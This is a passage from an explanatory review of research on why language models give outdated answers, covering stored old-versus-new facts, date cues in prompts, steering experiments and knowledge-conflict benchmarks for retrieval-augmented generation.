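For monthly scores, however, choosing by the latest score found the best model less often than choosing by the average, even though the latest score predicted each model's score more accurately. Most of its advantage came from changes that affected all the models together, as a month of unusually hard questions would, and these matter for predicting scores but not for ranking models. Once the team removed the errors that all 19 models shared, the latest score's advantage shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%. Chronos-2 kept an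 advantage of 23.3%, and choosing by its forecasts worked better than choosing by the average for both monthly and yearly scores.

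## Old and new facts stored in the same model

A model can give an outdated answer because it never learned the newer fact, or because it learned both facts and gives the older one a higher probability. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Llama 2, whose training data end in September 2022. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Tom Wolf. Josh Shapiro replaced him in January 2023, so the training data could not have included the change. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the model named Thomas Tuchel, who had left in December 2020. The club appointed two more coaches before the cutoff, so the training data probably mentioned them, but the answer doesn't show whether the model had learned about them.

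A better question may be enough to get a fact the model has already stored, but a missing fact has to come from further training or from a document in the prompt. To find out whether a model has stored a fact, researchers leave documents out of the prompt and vary the question.

### Testing whether the newer fact is stored

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, use the term parametric temporal conflict for a case where a model has stored the newer fact but favours the older one. Let q be an undated question, such as "Who is the head coach of Paris Saint-Germain?", and let d be a date after the change. A model has a conflict if

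P(old | q) > P(new | q) and P(new | q, d) ≫ P(old | q, d).

The model is more likely to give the older name when the question has no date, and clearly more likely to give the newer name when the question begins "As of" that date.

The team looked for conflicts among 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024, taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The posts were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. The team tested four open base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, because that training could obscure what the model had stored.

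Comparing the probabilities of two names isn't enough, since a model might give both a very low probability. The team therefore kept a case only if the newer name had an average log-probability of at least −3 per token after the dated question. That is about 5% per token, but the test is lenient for names that are easy to complete. A two-token name passes if its first token has a probability of 0.25% and its second is almost certain. Thresholds of −2.5 and −3.5 changed the four models' rates but not their order.

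The last two columns of the table show how often adding text to the undated question made the model favour the newer name. The added text was a short date prefix in one column and an instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact in the other.

| Model | Conflicts | Share of kept cases | Restored by a date | Restored by the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 101 | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
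| Qwen2.5-7B | 248 | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 481 | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 596 | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

The figures for dates are partly circular. A case counted as a conflict only if a dated question had already led the model to favour the newer name, so the 61–81% measures how often a different dated wording has the same effect, not the share of all outdated answers that a date would correct.

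Conflicts were also uncommon. Across all 8,746 changes, the older name outscored the newer one 53–54% of the time, little more than chance, so the models probably knew little about many of these posts. Of the cases where the older name scored higher, about 2% were conflicts for the smallest model and 13% for Llama. In the rest, the test doesn't show that the model had stored the newer fact.

All these results compare the probabilities the models assigned to two names. When the models generated text freely, they often produced definitions or other text instead of a name, and no intervention reliably made them produce the newer name.

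### Copying and shifting the internal state

Hossain and colleagues then looked for the conflict inside the network. They ran a model on the dated question and saved its internal state at the last token after one layer. They then ran it on the undated question, replacing the state at the same point with the saved one. At the most effective layer, this made the newer name win in 72–85% of cases, depending on the model.

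The most effective layers were the last six in both Qwen models, the last nine in Llama and the last 14 in Mistral. Success in the final layer is unsurprising, because the final state at the last token determines the next token, so copying that state more or less copies the answer. Finding an effect nearly as strong well before the end, as in Mistral, is more informative.

A copied state may already contain the newer name, so the team also tried an edit that could hardly contain any particular name. They averaged the difference between the dated and undated states over many conflicts about the same kind of post:

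Δ = average of [h(q, d) − h(q)],

where h is the state at the chosen layer. They then added a multiple of Δ to the state for an undated question, a technique known as steering. If the newer name wins after that, the name itself must have come from what the model had stored.

But any disturbance might tip a close contest between two names. The team therefore compared Δ with a random direction of the same length.

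| Model | Steering with Δ | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2% | 31.2% |

The direction of Δ clearly mattered in the Qwen models. In Mistral and Llama, Δ did only 5 to 7 points better than a random push, which suggests that the old and new names were nearly tied in many of their conflicts. In a separate test on posts not used to compute Δ, steering restored the newer name in 32–54% of conflicts, but it also changed 15–22% of answers where there was no conflict. Steering worked at least as well at an early layer, where copying the state did almost nothing, so the experiments don't locate the preference in any one layer.

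Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied contradictions that they had added to the training data. They trained four small models on biographies of invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about a university or employer. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on data without the contradictions. In both versions of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, confidence in an answer rose steadily until about layer 40. After that, it fell in the version trained with contradictions and kept rising in the other.

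Replacing the output of one attention layer (the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens) with that of the clean copy changed the answer in 21–67% of cases. For facts about real people and things, the figure was 14–43%. These facts came from *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of facts that change over time or are disputed. However, Pham and colleagues created the contradictions by replacing the correct fact in half of the texts, so the models had not acquired even these conflicts from ordinary text.

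Pham and colleagues found no common mechanism for settling contradictions. Replacing only the components that mattered in at least half of the cases had modest effects. They suggest that separate parts of the network retrieve each fact and that the stronger signal determines the answer. That would fit with a date strengthening the signal for the newer fact.

### Predicting which answers are out of date

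Hossain and colleagues knew in advance which questions involved a conflict in all their experiments. To test whether a program could find these questions, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the models' internal states. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random conflict above a random non-conflict, was between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. At the threshold they examined, it detected 3–23% of conflicts. An automatic system that steered only the answers flagged by the probe would therefore leave most conflicts unchanged.

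Elbadry and colleagues had much more success with a different target. Their probe predicted whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff, regardless of whether the model had stored a newer answer. Its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.93 on six chat models, while methods based on the model's confidence or consistency were close to chance. The model's internal states cannot record events from after the cutoff, so the probe presumably relied on signs that a change was likely, such as the type of position someone held or how long they had held it.

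Such a probe can help a system decide when to look something up. In a simulation where the system could check 20% of its answers, the probe caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for a baseline based on how readily such facts change. But knowing that a club has probably changed its coach doesn't show whether the model has stored the new coach's name.

### Vietnam's redrawn provinces

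On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its provinces from 63 to 34, mostly by merging neighbours. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) used the reform to test the written answers of 67 models, including many commercial chat models. One question asks which province contains Hòa Hiệp commune, in Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu. The question already contains the old answer, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, which the reform made part of Ho Chi Minh City.

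Each question had three versions: one without a cue, one with the prefix "As of" and a month after the reform, and one with the prefix "After the 2025 reorganisation". A model counted as having learned the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of the questions that named the reform. At least 20 models met this criterion.

Fourteen of those 20 models gave only the new province for at most 11% of plain questions, and the other six did so for 24–55%. When the question included a date, six of the 20 answered every question correctly, and answers with only the old province fell to 19% or less for all but two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (54%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (62%). Judged on plain questions alone, most of these models would have seemed never to have learned of the reform.

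The strict score excludes some useful answers, especially from Claude models. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone for only 2% of plain questions, but 86% of its answers mentioned the new province, usually after the old one. A user who reads the whole answer would learn about the change, but a program that extracts the first province named would usually get the old one.

Naming the reform may also encourage guessing, because a model given word of a merger can try a plausible neighbouring province. Three models that didn't meet the threshold went from no correct answers to between 19% and 43% when the question named the reform, but got only 1–8% right when it included a date. Including a date is therefore the better test of stored knowledge, but it can also lower accuracy. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 scored about 20 points lower with a date on wards whose province had not changed, because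 they assigned some of them to a neighbouring province.

A more serious objection is that someone who writes an old address may want the old province. Phan and Nguyen addressed this partly by leaving the province out of the question. Even then, 19 of the 20 models gave the new province alone for at most 11% of plain questions, so they weren't simply copying the old name from the question. Another test used only ward names that were valid after the reform and had also existed before it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of these questions, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first for 85–93%. The old answers from these two models therefore seem to depend on the old address, while DeepSeek's look more like a general tendency to use the older map.

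### A date in the question or in the system prompt

Many chat services put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Phan and Nguyen tested whether this is as effective as putting a date in the question. The table shows the share of answers that gave only the old province when the question didn't name one.

| Date given | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
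|---|---|---|
| "Today is …" in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| "As of …" in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models | 0% for seven of eight models |

With reasoning off, moving from the system-prompt date to "as of" in the question lowered the share for all eight models that they compared, by 74 points for GPT-6. (For Tencent's HY4, the drop was only 8 points and may be due to chance.)

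The two rows differ in wording as well as position, so the researchers also moved the same "today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question. This lowered the share for six of the eight models, by 14 to 76 points, which shows that position matters even when the wording is the same.

Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may tell the model when the present is, while a date in the question limits what the question is about. "Which province is this ward in, as of a month after the reform?" has only one correct answer. With a system-prompt date, the model has to connect three facts: the question is about the present, the present is after the reform, and the reform affected this ward. Reasoning before answering gives it a chance to do this. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't test it directly.

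Reasoning helped Claude Haiku 5.5 use a date in the question, raising its score from 20% to 94%, but it did not by itself remove the preference for old answers. When the question had no date, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new province 51% of the time without reasoning and 9% of the time with it. With reasoning, it often named both provinces and put the old one first.

Giving the models a tool to look up the date also helped little. With reasoning off, five of six never used it. When the conversation already contained the tool's result or an earlier mention of the date, 69–99% of their answers still gave only the old province.

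Phan and Nguyen designed these tests of position after seeing their main results, and ran most of them only once. In the few tests they repeated, overall rates varied by up to 10 points. This variation is too small to explain the largest effects but could explain some of the smaller ones.

### Two measures of the current year

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found that changing the date in the system prompt doesn't affect everything that depends on the current year, as it should if a model had a single, consistent representation of it. They asked the model for the current year, and they also had it continue phrases such as "In 2019 there" and "In 2027 there" to find the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" became more likely than "was" or "were".

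Across 13 base models, the year implied by verb tense differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues. Asking for the year worked badly before chat training. The base version of the smaller OLMo 2 model gave 2011 on average, with a standard deviation of 15 years across different wordings of the question. After fine-tuning on instructions and answers, it gave 2023 every time.

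The researchers then put "The current year is …" in the system prompt, with 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. One version of the model, fine-tuned with such system prompts, stated the target year correctly 94.6% of the time. However, its verb tenses matched the target only 1.7% of the time, and the year they implied stayed between 2019 and 2030. In newer models from other families, the implied year moved more often, but no model matched more than 53.3% of the targets.

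Most of those targets are further from the present than any date a chat service would use, so the test is harsher than ordinary use. Even so, a model that correctly repeats the date in its system prompt may not use it in other ways. That could partly explain why so many Vietnamese addresses stayed in their old provinces even when the system prompt included a date, although nobody has yet tested the two effects together.

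### Choosing an answer and producing one

Multiple-choice questions are another way to look for a stored fact. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called evolveQA from announcements by the cloud services AWS and Azure and from the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. Its 922 questions are about details that changed, such as the storage limit of a device. For each of 12 models, the correct answer was the latest one published before that model's cutoff, so a model that had learned everything in the announcements could have answered every question.

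The models gave the current answer to 12–51% of questions in free text and 53–76% in multiple choice. When their free-text answer was outdated, they chose the current one in multiple choice 32% of the time for disease outbreaks, 41% for Azure and 45% for AWS. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models had often stored the newer fact but failed to recall it.

Some of those choices must be lucky guesses, since with four options, for instance, guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Multiple choice also makes questions easier when nothing has changed, as a control set of unchanged facts shows. These are percentages of correct answers about AWS:

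| Model | Changed facts, free text | Changed facts, multiple choice | Unchanged facts, free text | Unchanged facts, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) | 27.0 | 63.3 | 46.4 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.6 | 60.0 | 55.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.5 | 65.0 | 33.1 | 73.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36 points higher on multiple choice than on free text, whether or not the fact had changed. For the other two models, the gain from multiple choice was only 4 to 6 points larger for changed facts than for unchanged ones. The large gap between formats is therefore weak evidence that old facts interfere with new ones. The lower free-text scores on changed facts are better evidence, although those questions may also have been harder for other reasons.

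Stating the current date generally didn't help, unlike in the studies of office holders and provinces. Part of the reason may be that articles about a politician or a reform usually include dates, while a page about a storage limit may give only the limit. Adding details about the product and feature helped more, by up to 11 points.

### Aligning a model to a target year

Including a date in every question is inconvenient for users, so some researchers have tried to change which year a model answers for by default. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's answers best matched the correct answers for 2019, although its training data ran until September 2022.

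The team compared fine-tuning on 5,000 questions and their answers for a chosen year with prompts that named a year and included worked examples. The fine-tuning questions contained no dates, and the team selected ones that the model could already sometimes answer, to teach it which answers to prefer rather than teach it new facts. The table gives F1 scores for the largest Llama 2 model on questions from other Wikipedia pages.

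| Method | Answers for 2021 | Answers for 2022 | Best match in any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt for 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning on answers from 2022 raised the score for that year by 62%, but the score against whichever year's answer matched best hardly changed. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed which stored answer the model gave rather than how many it had stored. Fine-tuning on answers from random years didn't move the model towards recent answers, so practice with this type of question can't explain the improvement.

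The aligned score of 27.9 was still only about half of the 55.4 reached when a correct answer for any year counted. Part of the gap arises because accepting any year gives an answer many more chances to match. But the model probably lacked some of the 2022 answers altogether, and this kind of fine-tuning can't supply them.

### Frequency in the training text

The most common explanation for the preference is that older facts have had more time to accumulate mentions, as in the earlier example of an office holder with 900 documents and a successor with 100. If this is right, models should favour the newer fact once enough text about it has appeared, and a date should help before then.

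Several findings fit this prediction. In the three larger models that Hossain and colleagues tested, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. For earlier changes, there had been more time for text using the newer name to accumulate. For later ones, the training data may have contained too little about the successor for the models to store the name at all. Llama 3.1, which has a later cutoff, still had many conflicts for changes between 2022 and 2024. Zhao and colleagues similarly suspect that Llama 2 favoured answers from 2019 because its training data contained less text about the most recent facts.

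Other evidence is less direct. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that models did worse on French trivia questions about recent decades than on older or timeless ones, possibly because encyclopedias and teaching materials repeat older facts more often. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tests 31 models and finds that they are more likely to give a memorised answer despite a contradictory statement in the prompt when the subject is mentioned more frequently. That suggests frequency strengthens a memory, but the competing fact in those tests is in the prompt instead of the weights.

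Only van Adrichem and colleagues compared a model's behaviour, in this case its use of verb tense, with counts from its training text. OLMo 2 is trained in two stages on different text. Counts of years and verb tenses in that text implied a current year of 2017 or 2020 for the first stage, depending on the counting method, and 2023 or 2024 for the second. The year implied by the models' own verb tenses also moved later, from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one.

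For facts, the equivalent count is missing. Hossain and colleagues tested the frequency explanation only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families, and Phan and Nguyen did not measure training data. In Hossain and colleagues' comparison, Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared only 38. They interpret this as a sign that the recency of the training data matters more than the model's design, but the Qwen models had far fewer conflicts to share. In both pairs, the shared conflicts make up about 40% of those in the model with fewer conflicts.

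Frequency in pretraining is also probably not the only influence on which fact a model gives. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Natural Questions, an older question-answering dataset, its answers moved towards those that were correct in 2017, probably because people had written the dataset's answers around then. A chat model could therefore favour old facts partly because its fine-tuning data is old. Researchers could separate the two influences with a model like OLMo 2, whose training text is public, by counting how often each office holder appears in the pretraining and fine-tuning data and checking which count better predicts the model's answer.

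## Synthetic conflicts and conflicts from real documents

A document in the prompt can supply a newer fact that the model never stored. Many systems add such documents automatically through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents related to the user's question and puts them in the prompt. This corrects an outdated answer only if the model follows the document instead of its parametric knowledge. In *Conflicts in Texts*, Liu and Roth (2025) give the example of a model that names Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services, although a document in the prompt names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024.

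Experiments on such context-memory conflicts have given very different results. Models kept their original answers in up to three quarters of cases in one experiment and in a few per cent in another. Many of these experiments used made-up documents about facts that had never changed.

### Four kinds of conflict

A conflict can be synthetic or come from real documents, and the fact it concerns may or may not have changed over time. These two properties are independent, so all four combinations are possible.

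The best-known experiments use synthetic documents about unchanging facts. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) swapped names in passages, so that in one the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had a language model write whole passages supporting answers that contradicted its memory. CounterFact, a dataset by Meng and colleagues (2022), uses short false statements, for example that someone from Singapore is a citizen of Pakistan.

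Real documents can also contradict a model about facts that never changed. For example, a model might answer that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873 when, according to a biography, he caught cholera. The model's answer was never correct, so it is an error rather than an outdated fact. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) collected thousands of such conflicts in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built the DRUID dataset from web pages about claims that fact-checkers had examined.

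Conversely, researchers can write synthetic documents about real changes. *StaleBench* (2026) uses 892 facts that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020 according to Wikidata, and states them in sentences made from templates. For WikiRecentChanges, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) had a language model write passages about changes from 2025.

Other studies use real documents about facts that have changed. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) puts current and historical documents in the same searchable collection. Phan and Nguyen used Vietnamese Wikipedia articles from before and after the reform of Vietnam's provinces, and filled the gaps with template passages.

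| | Unchanging fact | Fact that changed over time |
|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic document** | Longpre and colleagues' name swaps; Xie and colleagues' generated passages; CounterFact | *StaleBench*; WikiRecentChanges; ViAdminShift's template passages |
| **Real document** | Most of Kortukov and colleagues' conflicts; most of DRUID | HoH; ViAdminShift's Wikipedia passages |

The grid also leaves out whether a passage is true. The template passages in ViAdminShift are synthetic, but each was true on the date it carries. DRUID's web pages are real, meaning that nobody wrote them for the experiment, but some come from unreliable sites.

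The label "temporal" also needs checking. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a quality check for "temporal conflict" documents, which give a historical answer and show their age only by their date. A document passes if its answer differs from the current one and it has no label such as "archived". The check doesn't cover whether the historical answer was ever correct, so a document with an invented answer could pass.

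### Swapping a name

Longpre and colleagues started with a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer. They replaced every mention of the answer in the passage and changed nothing else, so if the model's answer changes, the replacement must be the reason. The table shows several replacements for "Saint Peter" in a passage about who guards the gates of heaven. The last column gives the percentage of passages in which the researchers judged the replacement grammatical, out of 80 to 100 passages of each kind.

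| Name in the passage | How they chose it | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Saint Peter | The original | 98% |
| Simon Peter | Another name for the same person | 86% |
| Mary Quant | The answer to another question, of the same type | 84% |
| John Wayne | Someone with a chosen level of popularity | 98% |
| The United Nations | An answer of a different type | 16% |

A grammatical passage can still be absurd. If a passage says that Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, guards the gates of heaven with "the keys to the kingdom", a reader has good reason to suspect a mistake. A model that answers "Saint Peter" has failed to follow the passage, but its answer is arguably better than "Mary Quant".

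The main experiments used T5, a Google model from before the chatbot era, which the team fine-tuned to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly from the original passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name of the same type. After fine-tuning on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, the model usually gave the new name in no more than half of cases and gave the original answer in up to 20%. After fine-tuning on NewsQA, which has questions about news articles, it gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases. The model gave the original answer most often on questions from its own fine-tuning data or similar ones, where it had already learned the answer.

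The researchers summarised the results with a memorisation ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of cases in which the model gives the original answer and p_s the share in which it gives the substitute. A model that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% of the time and something else 30% of the time has a ratio of 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. The ratio leaves out all other answers, so it can be much higher than the share of cases in which the model kept its answer. It rose with size across four versions of T5, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

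Absurd text can't fully explain these high figures, because the same kind of swap had a much smaller effect on a different system. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) tested a model that had learned to read several passages at once. Its memorisation ratio was below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. The ratio was higher when fewer of the retrieved passages contained the answer. This makes sense, because fine-tuning with many useless passages rewards a model for relying on its memory. Longpre and colleagues, who had fine-tuned their model with a single retrieved passage per question, also found that retrieval quality during training mattered.

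### Having a model write the evidence

Xie and colleagues wanted their false evidence to be coherent. They asked a model a question without documents and had it write a passage supporting its answer. They then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting that one. In one example, the model correctly answers that Paris was the capital of the Kingdom of France. The opposing passage gives the capital as Néma, a town in Mauritania, and places the royal palace there.

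The team then used a classifier to confirm that each passage supported its answer, and discarded questions on which the model changed its answer when given its own supporting passage. This procedure controls how stable the model's answer is and how clearly the opposing passage contradicts it. But it lacks the exact control of a name swap, because the opposing passage differs from the model's own in nearly every word.

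Some of the opposing passages were correct, because the team kept questions that a model had answered wrongly. For example, one model's answer for the producer of the film *The Cardinal* was Martin Ransohoff, and the opposing passage named the real producer, Otto Preminger.

On PopQA, a set of questions generated from Wikidata, the eight models mostly followed coherent passages when all the evidence contradicted their memory. When the team made the passages by swapping names instead, the models answered from memory far more often, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. In one of these passages, London was the capital of the United States and had the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington.

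The team then mixed passages for and against the remembered answer. The table shows memorisation ratios for four of the models and for a hypothetical reader who picks a passage at random and copies its answer.

| Passages supporting the remembered answer | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% |
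| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 83.7% |
| Random choice of passage | 0% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 67% |

Xie and colleagues describe this as a strong confirmation bias, but its strength varies a lot between models. With one passage on each side, all eight models had ratios between 43% and 65%, where an unbiased reader would score 50%. The results with three passages are more informative. GPT-4 chose its remembered answer 50% of the time when one passage supported it and two opposed it, but chose the opposing answer only 9% of the time when that answer had one passage against two. This shows a clear preference for its memory. PaLM 2 had the opposite preference, with corresponding figures of 16% and 30%. Before filtering, about half of GPT-4's remembered answers on PopQA were correct, so preferring them wasn't always a mistake.

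The order of the passages could matter more than memory. With one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 33% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 83% when it came last. GPT-4's ratio hardly changed with the order.

More recent methods combine features of both approaches by editing real documents. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) uses a language model to insert an altered fact into a Wikipedia article and update every other mention so that the article doesn't contradict itself. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) makes as few replacements as possible to get a document to support a plausible wrong answer of the same type as the correct one. The edited documents keep the length and style of real ones, but their central claim is false.

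### Correcting a model with a true passage

Earlier experiments had mostly tested whether a false document could change a model's correct answer. People who use retrieval usually want a true document to correct a wrong answer, so in 2024 Kortukov and colleagues looked for questions that a model got wrong and gave it the real passage containing the right answer.

The researchers first had a model answer questions from six existing datasets without any documents. They then removed every question whose answer was correct or compatible with the passage, for example one that was merely too vague. Finally, the model answered the remaining questions again with the passage in the prompt. It could give the correct answer, keep its wrong one or give a new wrong one.

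The second stage was important because a simple comparison of strings would mark "three" as wrong if the reference answer was "3". If the model then kept its correct answer, the experiment would count this as stubbornness. The team instead used a trained classifier to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. When they replaced it with exact matching and skipped the filtering, Llama 2 7B appeared to keep a wrong answer in 2% to 9% of cases, compared with 0.4% to 3.4% in the main experiment.

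Three open models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B) kept between 0.1% and 6.2% of their wrong answers, depending on the model and dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 3.5% on average but 12% on TriviaQA. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. Its last two columns are for experiments where the researchers removed the model's wrong answer from the passage or added it to the prompt.

| Dataset | Corrected its answer | Kept its wrong answer | Kept it, after removal | Kept it, after addition |
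|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| SQuAD | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 12.0% |
| NewsQA | 72.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| TriviaQA | 79.3% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 11.0% |
| SearchQA | 61.5% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| HotpotQA | 79.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 7.3% |

In the cases missing from the table, the model gave a new answer that was scored as wrong. The researchers examined 100 of these answers for Mixtral on Natural Questions and found that about two thirds were actually correct or just in the wrong format.

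### When the wrong answer is also in the passage

When models still kept a wrong answer despite a passage that contradicted it, the passage often mentioned that answer too. For example, a model asked to name the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show answered Beyoncé, and it kept that answer after reading a passage that named Coldplay as the headliners but mentioned Beyoncé as a special guest. For Llama 2 7B, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 32% to 88% of the cases where the model kept it, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 28% of all cases. The model was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep a wrong answer when the passage contained it.

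Kortukov and colleagues use the term parametric bias for the effect of what a model remembers on how it reads a passage. To test for it, they blanked out the first token of the model's wrong answer wherever it appeared in the passage, and the model kept that answer less often. They also added the wrong answer after the passage, introduced by the words "Unrelated text". This raised the share of wrong answers kept by Llama 2 7B by 7.9 points on average, compared with 4.8 points for Llama 2 70B and 4.3 points for the 7B model after fine-tuning on the task.

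The evidence that memory causes this is weaker than it seems. A model that reads carelessly might pick any name of the right type from the prompt, so it would sometimes pick its own earlier answer if the prompt contained it, even if memory did not affect how it read. Adding a wrong answer that the model had not given would separate the two explanations. If the model picked that answer just as often, careless reading would be enough to explain the effect.

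The problem could be more common with facts that have changed, because an up-to-date page often also mentions the old answer. An article about a company's new chief executive will probably name the previous one. Kortukov and colleagues checked this using the questions with changing answers from FreshQA, a regularly updated question set. The answer a model gave without documents appeared on the source web page for 23% to 33% of the questions, and about half of those answers were wrong. They didn't test how often the models kept such answers after reading the pages.

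### Why the two studies differ

The NewsQA figures differ greatly, from up to 75% in 2021 to under 1% in 2024, but the document is only one of several things that changed.

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on one dataset at a time, while Kortukov and colleagues used much newer models trained to follow instructions. Kortukov and colleagues also tried 30 wordings of the prompt and chose the ones that gave the most accurate answers. On four of the six datasets, the chosen wording included an instruction to extract the answer directly from the passage. They note that Si and colleagues (2023) used name swaps on GPT-3 models and found that those models kept their original answers less often than T5 had. This suggests that newer models would have followed the passage more often than T5 even without real documents.

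The questions also differed. Longpre and colleagues chose questions that the model had answered correctly, whereas Kortukov and colleagues chose questions that it had answered wrongly. A wrong answer is often little more than a guess, which should be easier to change than a well-learned fact. Xie and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When GPT-4 was given passages on both sides, its memorisation ratio rose to 80% for questions about the most popular subjects, which probably appeared most often in its training data.

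Xie and colleagues' experiment shows the effect of the document itself more clearly, because the same models received both name swaps and coherent passages. The models followed the coherent passages much more readily, even though these were also synthetic. Coherence made the difference in that experiment, and real passages are usually coherent.

The conflicts in Kortukov and colleagues' study are also mostly model errors, like the mistake about Tesla's illness, and reveal little about outdated facts. All six datasets date from 2019 or earlier, and the models came out in 2023 or later. If an answer had changed in between, the model might have learned the newer one, and the experiment would have counted it as wrong because the passage was outdated. The low percentages show that these models could accept corrections from a true passage, but not what happens when the model's answer used to be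 correct and appears in many of its training documents.

### Evidence from a web search

Kortukov and colleagues gave each model a single passage that always contained the answer. A search engine may not return one, and Hagström and colleagues built DRUID to find out what search engines do return. They took 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources, searched for each claim on Google and Bing, and kept the paragraphs that a ranking program rated most relevant. They also included the fact-checkers' own summaries. Two people labelled each of the 5,490 claim-evidence pairs by whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient.

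The researchers compared this evidence with CounterFact and with ConflictQA, the dataset from Xie and colleagues' study. They rewrote the items in both datasets as claims with evidence. In CounterFact, the evidence either repeats the false claim or restates it with the correct name.

| | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of evidence | Much the shortest | Longer | Longest |
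| Readability | Easiest to read | Harder | Harder |
| Hedging, such as "may" or "possibly" | Very little | Less than DRUID | Most |
| Evidence that contradicts Llama 3.1 8B | 97% of supporting evidence | 71% of refuting evidence | 58% of supporting evidence |

CounterFact is deliberately simple. Its evidence is one short sentence in which only one name varies, so researchers can trace how that name affects the network's internal calculations. But a search engine seldom returns a single sentence that repeats the user's claim word for word. About half of the evidence in DRUID had no clear stance or was insufficient to settle the claim, and neither synthetic dataset includes evidence of this kind.

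The last row counts a conflict when the model's verdict without evidence is the opposite of the evidence's stance. Hagström and colleagues conclude that conflicts are rare in retrieved text, which seems inconsistent with the 58% figure. But that figure covers only supporting evidence, and evidence without a clear stance can't produce a conflict under their definition, so the share of all retrieved evidence must be lower. The claims are also unusual because fact-checkers choose statements that people dispute, so ordinary questions might well produce fewer conflicts.

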